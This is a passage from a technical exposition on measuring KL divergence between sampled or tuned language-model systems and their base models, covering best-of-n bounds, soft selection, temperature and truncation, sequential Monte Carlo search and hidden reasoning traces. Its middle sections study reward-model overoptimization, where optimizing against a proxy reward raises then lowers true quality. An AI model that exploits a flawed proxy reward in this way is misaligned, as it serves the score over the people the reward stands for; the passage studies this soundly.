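where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. However large n is, the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, because the system can at most double the probability of the better output. The formula keeps growing with log n.

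If the highest-scoring answer has probability ε under the sampled model, the KL can't exceed log(1/ε), and it levels off once n is well above 1/ε. For factual questions with short answers, the KL can reach this limit at small n. On "What is the capital of France?" and similar prompts, the researchers found that the formula overestimated the KL for Google's Gemma 9B even at n ≈ 20.

For long answers the formula is usually excellent. Let C be the probability that two independent draws are the same text. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the KL by at most

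2n(n − 1)C,

which is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws. If two draws coincide once in 10,000 times, the error at n = 16 is at most 0.048 nats. If no text has a probability above δ, then C is at most δ, and the formula is nearly exact whenever n²δ is much less than 1. A 300-token answer sampled at temperature 1 will often have a probability far below anything that matters here.

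This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because repeats among low-scoring answers do little harm. The probability of the winning answers is what matters. Gao and colleagues give the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 was "A sponge", which the model may well have produced several times in a large sample. The best of 30,000 was a full sentence about potholes, which the model would probably almost never repeat.

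### An estimator that uses the winner's probability

When answers are short, one can do better by looking up ε, the probability that the sampled model gives to the selected answer. The estimator that Beirami and colleagues propose is

dₙ(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] log{[1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε}.

This formula is the exact KL for a simple case, in which the best answer has probability ε and all the others are so improbable that they never repeat. The system returns the best answer unless all n draws miss it, so its probability rises from ε to 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gives the last term. The rest comes from averaging log n + (n − 1) log u over percentiles below 1 − ε.

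If ε is the probability of the highest-scoring possible answer, dₙ(ε) is a proven upper bound, again by the data-processing inequality. Nobody knows which answer that is, so the estimator uses the probability of the highest-scoring answer among the n samples. Its average is conjectured, but not proved, to be an upper bound too. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, and the estimate never exceeds the original formula.

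For the two-output example, ε is always 1/2:

| n | True KL | Estimator | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.179 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.459 | 0.499 | 0.636 |
| 16 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 5.909 |

The estimator is noisier when a very good answer is rare. Another example has five possible outputs, of which the best has probability 0.0001 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, the true KL is 1.41 nats and the formula gives 3.62. The estimator returns 1.39 for 99% of selected answers and 3.62 for the remaining 1%, so its average is right, but a small sample would probably miss the second value.

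The standard deviation of an average falls only with the square root of the number of selected answers. Beirami and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say that averaging over a number proportional to log n × log(1/δ) guarantees a standard deviation below δ. At n = 16, each estimate lies between 0 and 1.84, so its standard deviation is at most 0.92, and guaranteeing 0.05 for one prompt takes about 340 selected answers. In an average over many prompts, one or two selected answers per prompt are usually enough.

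### Ties, other divergences and other selection rules

Beirami and colleagues assume that there are finitely many outputs and that no two have the same reward. Youssef Mroueh removes both assumptions in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The result still holds with ties if the system chooses among equally scored outputs with the same relative frequencies as ordinary sampling, as it does when it keeps whichever it drew first. Mroueh also states that the formula is exact when the set of outputs is infinite, each output has its own reward, and the distribution of rewards is continuous and strictly increasing.

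The same method gives bounds for other divergences. KL in the opposite direction, from the sampled model to best-of-n, is at most n − 1 − log n. At n = 16, this bound is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the usual direction. The bound is larger because selection makes low-scoring answers extremely rare. The chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.3 at n = 16.

The formula is an upper bound for any way of choosing one of n independent draws, including a majority vote. If a set of outputs has total probability a, at least one draw falls in it with probability 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ, so no selection rule can give the set a higher probability. Choosing the highest of n continuous scores reaches this limit for every top fraction of the ranking at once. No rule can therefore concentrate probability more, and KL is largest when probability is most concentrated. The toy pipeline used log n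 as the limit for selection, which is correct for the maximum log-ratio, but the limit for KL is lower by (n − 1)/n.

### Soft best-of-n

Some systems select less strictly. In soft best-of-n, the system draws n answers and returns each with a probability proportional to exp(β × reward). A β of zero is ordinary sampling, and as β grows the rule approaches best-of-n. (Here β multiplies the reward, whereas in the KL penalty it divides it.) Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the KL from the sampled model is at most

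log { n / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−βR)] }.

For n = 16 and βR = 2, this bound is 1.66 nats. It approaches log n, or 2.77 nats, as β grows. The original formula also covers soft selection, by the argument about selection rules above. At n = 16 it gives 1.84 nats, which is the tighter bound once βR exceeds about 2.3.

Soft selection is used because the reward model may be wrong. Aminian and colleagues generated answers with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and used another language model to judge the answers' true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell when n became large, and soft selection reduced the drop.

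Their bound depends only on the range of the rewards, so it can't tell whether high rewards are common or rare. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, use the selection probabilities themselves. For each set of candidates, they compute

log n − (entropy of the n selection probabilities).

With four candidates and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, this is 0.45 nats. Its average over many candidate sets is a proven upper bound on the KL of soft best-of-n, and it is never higher than Aminian and colleagues' bound. Soft best-of-n approximates an ideal policy that reweights all possible outputs by exp(β × reward), and the average exceeds that policy's KL by at most log 2. A numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15 nats. The computation needs only rewards, not token probabilities.

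For ordinary best-of-n, the bound is the average of log(n/k), where k is the number of candidates tied for the top score. Without ties this is log n, nearly a nat higher than the formula, but with many repeated answers it is much tighter than the formula. In the two-output example at n = 16, it averages about 0.73 nats, close to the true 0.693. One can check for repeated winners by counting them, and unlike the estimator based on ε, this bound doesn't rest on a conjecture.

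Phan and colleagues add a matching lower bound. Their method repeatedly compares a selected answer with n − 1 fresh draws and averages its probability of being selected. Multiplying that average by n estimates how much selection raised the answer's probability. The logarithm of this estimate is too low on average, but the bias vanishes as the number of repetitions grows. Together, the two bounds bracket the KL without requiring the probability of a selected answer to be computed.

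### Selection on top of a tuned model

All these figures measure divergence from the model that produced the draws. Call it P, the base model Q and the system with selection S. Splitting the total at P, as in the toy pipeline, gives

KL(S||Q) = KL(S||P) + E [ log P(y) − log Q(y) ], with y drawn from S.

For continuous scores, KL(S||P) is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other term in the total KL is the tuned-to-base log-ratio averaged over selected answers, whereas an earlier measurement of KL(P||Q) averages it over answers sampled without selection.

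A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. It assumes that the log-ratios of the tuned model's outputs are normally distributed, with a mean of 6.69 nats and a standard deviation of 3.32 (figures borrowed from the GPT-2 sentiment model), and are perfectly correlated with the reward used for selection. The best of 16 answers then also has the highest log-ratio. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.766, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an online reference page, so the log-ratio of selected answers averages 6.69 + 1.766 × 3.32 = 12.55 nats. Adding 1.84 nats for the selection itself gives a total of 14.4 nats. Averaging the log-ratio over unselected answers would give a total of only 8.5 nats.

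| n (hypothetical system) | Selection term | Average log-ratio, selected answers | End-to-end KL | Result with unselected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.69 | 6.69 | 6.69 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.11 | 10.74 | 7.33 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 12.55 | 14.39 | 8.53 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 15.02 | 18.63 | 10.31 |

Perfect correlation is the extreme case, and it would occur if training reached the optimum of the KL-penalized objective and the developer then selected with the same reward model. At that optimum, each output's log-ratio is its reward divided by the penalty strength, minus a constant, so the answer with the highest reward also has the highest log-ratio. Real training stops short of that optimum, and the log-ratio also reflects length and style, which the reward may ignore. If the reward and log-ratio are jointly normal, the total at n = 16 would be 11.5 nats with a correlation of 0.5 and 2.7 nats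 with a correlation of −1.

Best-of-n sampling can increase the total KL by more than log n. Selection can add at most log n to the log-ratio of any single output, but it also shifts the average toward outputs whose log-ratios were already high. For the system I assumed in the GPT-2 section, with a KL of 100 nats and a standard deviation of 40, best-of-16 would raise the total to 172 nats if the selection score were perfectly correlated with the log-ratio.

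Someone who has only unselected samples can still bound the total. The average log-ratio can move by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between S and P. By Mroueh's bound, that is at most

standard deviation × (n − 1)/√(2n − 1).

For the hypothetical system at n = 16, the shift is at most 8.9 nats and the end-to-end KL is at most 17.5 nats. These bounds hold for any shape of the distribution and any relationship between the scores and the log-ratios.

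Measuring the average directly is better, and it doesn't require n new draws for every selected answer. Gao and colleagues used an estimator from WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system, to get average rewards for many values of n from one pool, and the same method works for log-ratios. Draw N answers to a prompt, with N at least n, and sort them from the lowest score to the highest. The answer in position i is the best of a randomly chosen subset of n with probability

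C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the log-ratios by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of their average over selected answers. For example, suppose a pool of four answers has log-ratios of 2, 5, 8 and 9 nats, in order of score. For n = 2 the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so the average over selected answers is 8 nats, compared with 6 over the whole pool.

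One pool of 100 answers per prompt gives the end-to-end KL for every n up to 100, with a single pass through the tuned model and the base model. If answers repeat, one of the corrected estimates above should replace the formula's term. These methods don't apply to a model fine-tuned on selected answers, because that model has its own probabilities.

### Reward curves against KL

The formula's best-known use is in Gao and colleagues' 2022 study of what happens when a system optimizes an imperfect reward too hard. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against the proxies and measured how the gold score changed.

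The starting policies were GPT-3 models that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Every KL in the study is relative to these fine-tuned models, so it excludes the divergence between them and pretrained GPT-3. The researchers measured KL using the policy itself for reinforcement learning and computed it from the formula for best-of-n.

In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL, and scores shifted so that the starting policy has zero, the fitted curves are

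best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve declines more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. The researchers note that the reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

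"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases the form of its best-of-n curve on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tests the curve's prediction with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new results matched the prediction.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it, but its peak was higher. The methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. A change unrelated to the reward can raise KL without improving either score, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while adding very little KL.

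Using an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n doesn't weaken this result. If some prompts had short, repeated answers, best-of-n's true KL was lower than the plots show, and the difference between the methods was larger.

### Why equal KLs don't mean equal optimization

The chain rule explains why the two methods can spend KL so differently. With each output's reward as its label, the split from the first section becomes

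KL(P||Q) = KL between rewards + average KL within each reward level.

Best-of-n affects only the first part. Among answers with the winning score, it selects one with the same relative probabilities as the sampled model. A trained policy can also change its style, length and wording among equally scored answers, which adds to the second part. Suppose rewards are normally distributed and training raises their average by two standard deviations without changing the shape. The first part is then 2 nats. If the policy's total KL is 50 nats, the other 48 come from changes that made no difference to the reward.

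The KL between reward distributions is therefore more informative than the total for comparing methods. It can be approximated using only the scores of samples from both models, grouped into bins. It doesn't measure quality, because the reward may be a poor proxy. The total also matters for safety, because a change the reward model ignores may be harmful.

Best-of-n gains nearly as much reward as any policy could for the same KL. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-16 raises the average by 1.77 standard deviations, while the most any policy could gain with the same KL of 1.84 nats is 1.92. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gets closer still with a variant that draws a random, Poisson-distributed number of candidates. When reward is measured by percentile, the variant's KL is within about 0.007 nats of the optimal policy's. *The Asymptotics of Language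 Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that, for long texts whose symbols depend on earlier ones, the KL per symbol between best-of-n and the optimum of KL-constrained reinforcement learning tends to zero, though the total KL between them need not.

A method with lower KL can need more computation. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a rule that keeps drawing until an answer's score passes a threshold. At a 90% win rate against an ordinary draw from the base model, best-of-n needs 9 draws and has a KL of 1.31 nats. The threshold rule needs an average of 5 draws and has a KL of 1.61 nats.

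Training methods that skip the reward model show similar differences. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. Quality again rose and then fell as KL grew. At the same penalty strength, IPO generally ended with a lower KL than the other two methods, and the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger ones. A published penalty strength is therefore little help in estimating the KL that a run reached.

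Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support using the square root of KL on the horizontal axis more strongly than they support either curve.

### How much KL the preference data can support

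Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the gold score, but they had no clean law for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one in September 2026. In their model, a policy's average gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL from the reference policy, M is the number of preference comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from K is the square-root law in the first section. The limit from M holds because the comparisons contain information only about the responses that appear in them. There are at most 2M of those, and about 2pM are relevant to a prompt. No policy can expect to do better than picking the best of them, and the best of m normal rewards is at most about σ√(2 log m) above average.

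The law suggests raising K no further than about log(pM). Beyond that, a larger KL can't improve the guarantee, and with an imperfect proxy it may do harm. With 300,000 comparisons and an assumed p of 0.01, the limit is 8.7 nats. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only 2.3 nats. However, p is a stylized quantity that nobody has measured.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they sampled 8,192 responses from their instruction-tuned reference model. They increased n to 8,192, where the formula gives a KL divergence of 8.0 nats, and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. The table gives R² for each curve they fitted to those peaks.

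| Proxy and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The fits clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish the predicted √(log M) from log M much less well, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not statistically significant in any setting. This is expected because log M only ranged from 6.4 to 12.6, and √(log M) is nearly linear in log M over that range.

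These fits test how the gain depends on data but not how it depends on KL, because n was set to whatever value gave the highest gold score. The law also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting of the same 8,192 responses, an idealized version of reinforcement learning. They computed its KL within each pool as log 8,192 minus the entropy of the weights, which is Phan and colleagues' estimator. This estimate cannot exceed about 9.0 nats, even if the ideal policy that the reweighting approximates is much further from the reference.

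Both procedures only reweight answers that the reference model has already written, without training a policy. The upper limit of σ√(2K) would also apply to a trained policy under the same assumptions about rewards. But a policy whose KL comes mostly from changes unrelated to the reward would fall well short of that limit, so its K doesn't measure how much it has been optimized for the reward.

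## Temperature, truncation, search and hidden reasoning

Ordinary sampling settings can add tens of nats to the end-to-end KL without changing the model's weights. The GPT-2 and Tülu 3 measurements apply to sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation, but many deployed systems use other settings.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p, discards the rest and rescales. Each step is therefore an exact filter. If the kept tokens have total probability m, the log-ratio and the KL for that step are both −log m.

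With top-p sampling at p = 0.95, the retained probability mass m is at least 0.95, so truncation adds at most 0.051 nats of KL divergence per token and at most 25.6 nats over 500 tokens. If every step reached this maximum, an untruncated sample from the base model would avoid all the discarded tokens with probability 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion.

The actual divergence is usually lower, because one token often has more than 95% of the probability. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, limited a 2-billion-parameter model to its 20 most likely tokens (top-k sampling), then applied top-p 0.95. The kept tokens had 99% of the probability on average, which suggests about 0.01 nats per token, or 5 nats over 500 tokens. Top-k has no guaranteed cap, though. If the 20 most likely tokens have only 40% of the probability at some position,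 that position adds 0.92 nats. The same formula applies to software that forces valid JSON by blocking tokens, where m is the total probability of the tokens it allows.

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has only one possible output. The KL is then the base model's surprisal of that output, −log Q(y), which can be computed exactly in a single scoring pass. At an average surprisal of 0.2 nats per token, a 500-token answer has a KL of 100 nats.

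Temperature T raises each token probability q(v) to the power 1/T and rescales:

q_T(v) = q(v)^(1/T) / Z, where Z = Σ q(u)^(1/T) over all tokens u.

The log-ratio of a token is (1/T − 1) log q(v) − log Z, so the KL for one step is

(1/T − 1) Σ q_T(v) log q(v) − log Z.

The table applies several settings to a base model that gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Setting | New probabilities | KL per token | 500 such tokens |
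|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.16 | 0.021 | 10 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.69, 0.26, 0.05 | 0.023 | 11 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.091 | 46 |
| Top-p 0.8 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.105 | 53 |
| Greedy | 1, 0, 0 | 0.511 | 255 |

### Scoring with the wrong probabilities

Suppose the system is the base model sampled at temperature 0.5, and someone scores its texts with the network's unmodified probabilities. Each text then gets the same score under the system as under the base model, so the estimated KL is exactly zero, as it would be for every row of the table.

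The error is less obvious with a tuned network. Let P be the network's own distribution and P′ the distribution after applying the sampling settings. Scoring samples from P′ with P makes the estimate too low by KL(P′||P), just as when one program samples the answers and another scores them.

This mistake is easy to make because the inference program vLLM, according to its user guide, returns log-probabilities from before temperature and truncation by default. Its `processed_logprobs` setting returns the adjusted values. The KL estimate requires adjusted values for the deployed system and raw values for the base model.

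The raw probabilities of the sampled tokens are not enough to correct a temperature error afterwards, because the correction depends on Z at every step, and so on the whole next-token distribution (*Surprise Masking*, 2026). Correcting for truncation requires the kept probability m at every step, and recomputing m later can introduce errors. When Wang and colleagues recomputed the kept sets in their training program, about 0.06% of the sampled tokens fell outside them because of numerical differences, so they added those tokens back. Without that fix, about a quarter of 500-token answers would contain a token that the recomputed sampler could not have produced. *DeepSeek-V3.2* avoids the problem by saving the kept sets during sampling and reusing them in training.

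For a truncated tuned network, the correct log-ratio of a kept token is log P(v) − log m − log Q(v), where m is the total probability of the kept tokens under P. Truncation can lower the end-to-end KL as well as raise it. Suppose tuning raised a rare token's probability from one in a million to 4%, and one other token has the remaining probability in both models. The KL is 0.385 nats before truncation and almost zero after top-p at 0.95 discards the rare token.

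Ignoring truncation during training can also damage the model. Wang and colleagues examine training where the samples come from a truncated sampler but the update uses the full distribution. They show that adding a constant to every answer's advantage (its reward relative to the group's average) then moves the policy toward or away from the sampler, depending on the constant's sign. With exact sampling, the constant has no effect on average. In their runs that used truncated sampling and counted over-length answers as failures, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell from 45.8% to zero within 50 steps. When the update used the truncated probabilities instead, accuracy was 69.2% after 100 steps. Of 55 entries in their survey that disclosed the training sampler, 7 left the mismatch uncorrected.

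### Whether these nats matter for safety

There is a good argument that truncation is harmless, or even an improvement. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that training heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a word that then appears. Models therefore leave some probability on words that nobody would write in that context. Discarding those words can bring the output closer to human text, even though it increases the KL from the base model.

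The divergence also builds up slowly. Top-p at 0.95 multiplies the probability of any token by at most 1.053 at each step, and that of any event decided by the first ten tokens by at most 1.67. The 25.6 nats come mostly from an event of little concern, a run of 500 tokens with no unlikely ones.

Low temperatures are harder to dismiss. *Surprise Masking*, which is about leaks of private training data, works out what happens to a particular string as the temperature falls to zero. If every token of the string is the model's first choice at its step, the probability of the string approaches one. Suppose a model has memorized a 20-token string containing someone's address, and gives each token a probability of 0.6. At temperature 1 the string appears once in about 27,000 samples, and under greedy decoding it appears every time. That is a log-ratio of only 10.2 nats, yet a test with a few thousand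 samples at temperature 1 would probably have missed the leak. (If one of the tokens is only the second choice, greedy decoding never produces the string.)

The nats added by the sampling settings matter if the evidence that the base model is safe comes from samples at temperature 1. If people tested the base model at the deployed temperature, they can use it at that temperature as the reference, which removes much of this part of the KL. This fails for greedy decoding or truncation, because the KL is infinite if the system can return something that the restricted base model cannot. A more general solution is to keep the temperature-1 base model as the reference and report the average of log(P′/P) separately from the average of log(P/Q), both over final outputs. Readers can then see how many nats came from the settings.

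### Sampling from a sharpened base model

A more elaborate sampler can change a base model's behaviour about as much as training does. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) draws answers from the power distribution, where the probability of each complete text is proportional to its base-model probability raised to a power α. The paper uses α = 4.

Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at temperature 1/4, because temperature rescales the probabilities at every token and the power distribution rescales them only once, over whole texts. Suppose a base model has four possible texts, *ax* with probability 0.4 and *bx*, *by* and *bz* with 0.2 each, and let α = 2. The squared probabilities are 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the power distribution raises *ax* to 0.16/0.28 = 0.57. At temperature 1/2, *ax* falls to 0.16/0.52 = 0.31, because the three texts that start with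 *b* have a combined probability of 0.6, which gives *b* a probability of 0.36/0.52 as the first letter. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.060 nats for the power distribution and 0.018 nats for sampling at temperature 1/2.

Summing the fourth powers of the probabilities of all possible texts is infeasible, so Karan and Du use a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. It extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block it tries ten revisions, each time picking a random position, rewriting everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version according to the base model's probabilities. By their figures, this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems was 49.6% for ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature, 74.8% for power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On programming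 problems, accuracy was 57.3% for power sampling and 53.7% after reinforcement learning.

The gains don't carry over everywhere. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The model solved 10.0% of the 2022 to 2024 problems, the same as with ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and slightly less than with greedy decoding. Across the AIME problems, the share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, so sharpening evidently amplifies a base model's undesirable tendencies as well as its useful ones.

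Karan and Du also found that the reinforcement-learning model's answers cluster where the base model's likelihood is highest. It's tempting to conclude that such a model has stayed close to its base, but that doesn't follow. For any system S,

KL(S||Q) = average surprisal of S's outputs under Q − entropy of S.

The KL depends on both the surprisal, which falls when the system chooses likelier texts, and the entropy, which falls when it always chooses similar texts. A per-token average can also mislead, because the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at scattered clusters of high-uncertainty points, according to *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

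### Bounding the KL of a search procedure

For a method like power sampling, nobody can compute the probability of a returned text, because very many sequences of steps could have produced it. But since entropy is never negative, the identity above still implies that the KL is at most the average surprisal of the outputs under the base model. This bound holds for any search that returns text. It is exact for deterministic searches, such as ordinary beam search, but can be very loose for random ones. Karan and Du's power-sampled answers averaged 679 tokens, so at an assumed surprisal of 0.2 nats per token the bound would be 136 nats.

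Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can give tighter bounds. Write the target distribution as Q(y)φ(y)/Z, where φ scores complete texts and Z is the normalizing constant. For the power distribution, φ(y) = Q(y)^(α−1). The KL from the base model to this target is

KL(target||Q) = E [ log φ(y) ] − log Z, with y drawn from the target,

and log Z is the difficult part. An SMC sampler writes K texts in parallel. After each token it weights every partial text by how well it fits the target, then copies texts with high weights in place of those with low weights. At the end it returns one text, chosen at random in proportion to the final weights.

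The product of the average weights from all the steps is an unbiased estimate Ẑ of the normalizing constant Z. The average of log Ẑ is a lower bound on log Z, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adds an upper bound. The method places one exact sample from the target among the K texts and keeps it through every round of copying. This makes runs with a large Ẑ more likely, in exact proportion to Ẑ, so the average of log Ẑ becomes at least log Z.

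In the four-text example, log Z = log 0.28 = −1.273. The table shows the average bounds when the base model proposes whole texts.

| Texts, K | Lower bound on log Z | Upper bound on log Z | Implied KL(target \|\| base) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.332 | −1.213 | 0 to 0.119 |
| 2 | −1.304 | −1.242 | 0.029 to 0.091 |
| 10 | −1.279 | −1.267 | 0.053 to 0.066 |

The ranges narrow toward the true value of 0.060 nats. Computing the last column also requires averaging log φ over exact samples from the target, which are available here but not for most targets.

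Zhao and colleagues tested their bounds on a rare event. The base model was a small network trained on children's stories, and the target was its own distribution restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. For a pass-or-fail target, the KL is −log Z, which equals the log(1/a) of an exact filter. The base model could need hundreds of thousands of samples to produce one such story. If one story in 200,000 passed, the KL would be 12.2 nats. Weighting complete stories from the base model generally failed because none of them passed. The researchers then trained a network to predict from a partial story how likely the finished one was to pass. Using those predictions to choose tokens made both bounds tight with far fewer stories.

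However, a deployed search returns the sampler's output, which only approximates the target. Zhao and colleagues show that the divergence KL(S||target) of a sampler S is at most log Z minus the average of log Ẑ. Combining this with the definition of the target makes log Z cancel:

KL(S||Q) ≤ E [ log φ(y) ] − E [ log Ẑ ], with y drawn from S.

Both averages come from ordinary runs of the sampler, so this bound needs no exact target sample. If the base model proposes K complete texts and a single final weighting selects one of them, the bound is the same as Phan and colleagues' bound, log K minus the entropy of the selection probabilities. In the four-text example with K = 2, the bound is 0.027 nats and the sampler's true KL is 0.013. Both are well below the target's 0.060, because choosing between only two texts limits how far the sampler can move from the base model.

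Assuming that a search reaches its target distribution can therefore give the wrong KL. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) reports that even its relatively simple experiments used too few parallel texts for the output distribution to be close to the target, and that the bound on KL(S||target) may be loose.

Researchers can find out which sampler comes closest to a target without knowing Z. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) estimates log Z − KL(S||target) for each sampler, and Z is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking doesn't give the distance from the base model.

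*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) applies SMC to Karan and Du's power-sampling target. On the same 500 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 71.5% in 1.6 times the time of ordinary sampling, while the Markov chain method solved 70.6% in 28 times the time. Another reason to prefer SMC is that each run also produces the weights for Ẑ, which give an upper bound on the KL with almost no extra computation. The Markov chain method has no comparable by-product. If the search runs on a tuned model, these formulas give the KL from that model. The KL from the base model also includes the tuned-to-base log-ratio averaged over the search's outputs, as with best-of-n.

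### Hidden reasoning

Many reasoning models write a long trace before the answer, and the user may see only the answer. By the data-processing inequality, the KL over the full output, trace included, is an upper bound on the KL over visible answers, but the bound can be very loose. Suppose the full output has a KL of 80 nats, and the answer is "yes" or "no". If the base model gives each answer a probability of at least 10%, the answer-level KL can't exceed log 10, or 2.3 nats. The other 78 nats or so come from differences between traces that end in the same answer.

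The trace-level KL is easier to measure because both networks can score every token, but it requires the base model to write a trace in the same format. If the base model answers directly, its probability for the answer can be computed without averaging over traces, but there is no trace-level KL to compute.

The probability of an answer a is the average of P(a | trace) over all possible traces, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. We can estimate the logarithm of this probability by sampling K traces from the model, averaging P(a | trace) over them, and taking the log. This estimate is too low on average, for the same reason that log Ẑ is. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) explains that with a single trace, the average shortfall equals the KL from the model's usual distribution over traces to its distribution given that the answer is a.

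This is called nested-sampling bias, because one average is estimated inside another. It affects both terms of the log-ratio log P(a) − log Q(a). Underestimating the system's term lowers the KL estimate, and underestimating the base model's term raises it. These errors don't usually cancel. In the following example, 90% of the system's traces lead to a particular answer, compared with 10% of the base model's. A trace that leads to the answer gives it a probability of almost 1, and any other trace gives it a probability of one in a million.

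| Quantity | True value | Average estimate, 10 traces each |
|---|---|---|
| log P(a), system | −0.105 | −0.111 |
| log Q(a), base model | −2.303 | −6.101 |
| Log-ratio | 2.197 | 5.990 |

Nearly all the error comes from the base model. In 35% of samples of ten base-model traces, none reaches the answer, and the estimated log-probability is then −13.8. With 100 traces, the error in the base model's log-probability falls to about 0.05 nats. An answer-level KL estimated from a few traces is often too high, because answers the system favours tend to be rarer under the base model.

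Computing an upper bound on the system's term takes no extra computation. When the system writes a trace and then an answer, that trace is an exact sample from the traces that lead to that answer. As Zhao and colleagues point out for models of this kind, averaging it with K − 1 fresh traces turns the estimate into an upper bound. This is harder for the base model because the answer came from the system. Someone would have to run the base model until it gave that answer, or sample such traces approximately. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) does the latter with a Markov chain, because direct sampling isn't possible.

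For short answers, Van Opheusden and colleagues' estimator for rare passes removes the bias completely if "pass" means giving the answer a. It draws complete traces and answers from the base model until a appears, and gives an unbiased estimate of −log Q(a). Fresh draws from the system give an estimate of −log P(a) in the same way, and subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an unbiased estimate of the log-ratio. On a question with four possible answers, the system's part takes four draws on average, whatever their probabilities. A paragraph of text would take far too many draws to reappear, so the trace-level KL may be the only practical bound.

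### Tools

An agent's transcript alternates between tokens the model writes and replies from tools or users. Write aₜ for the model's t-th turn, oₜ for the reply, and h for everything before each of them. The probability of the transcript is then

P(a₁ | h) × E(o₁ | h) × P(a₂ | h) × E(o₂ | h) × …,

where E is the environment. If the base model works in the same environment, its transcript probability contains the same E factors, and they cancel in the ratio. What remains is the sum of log P(aₜ | h) − log Q(aₜ | h) over the model's own turns.

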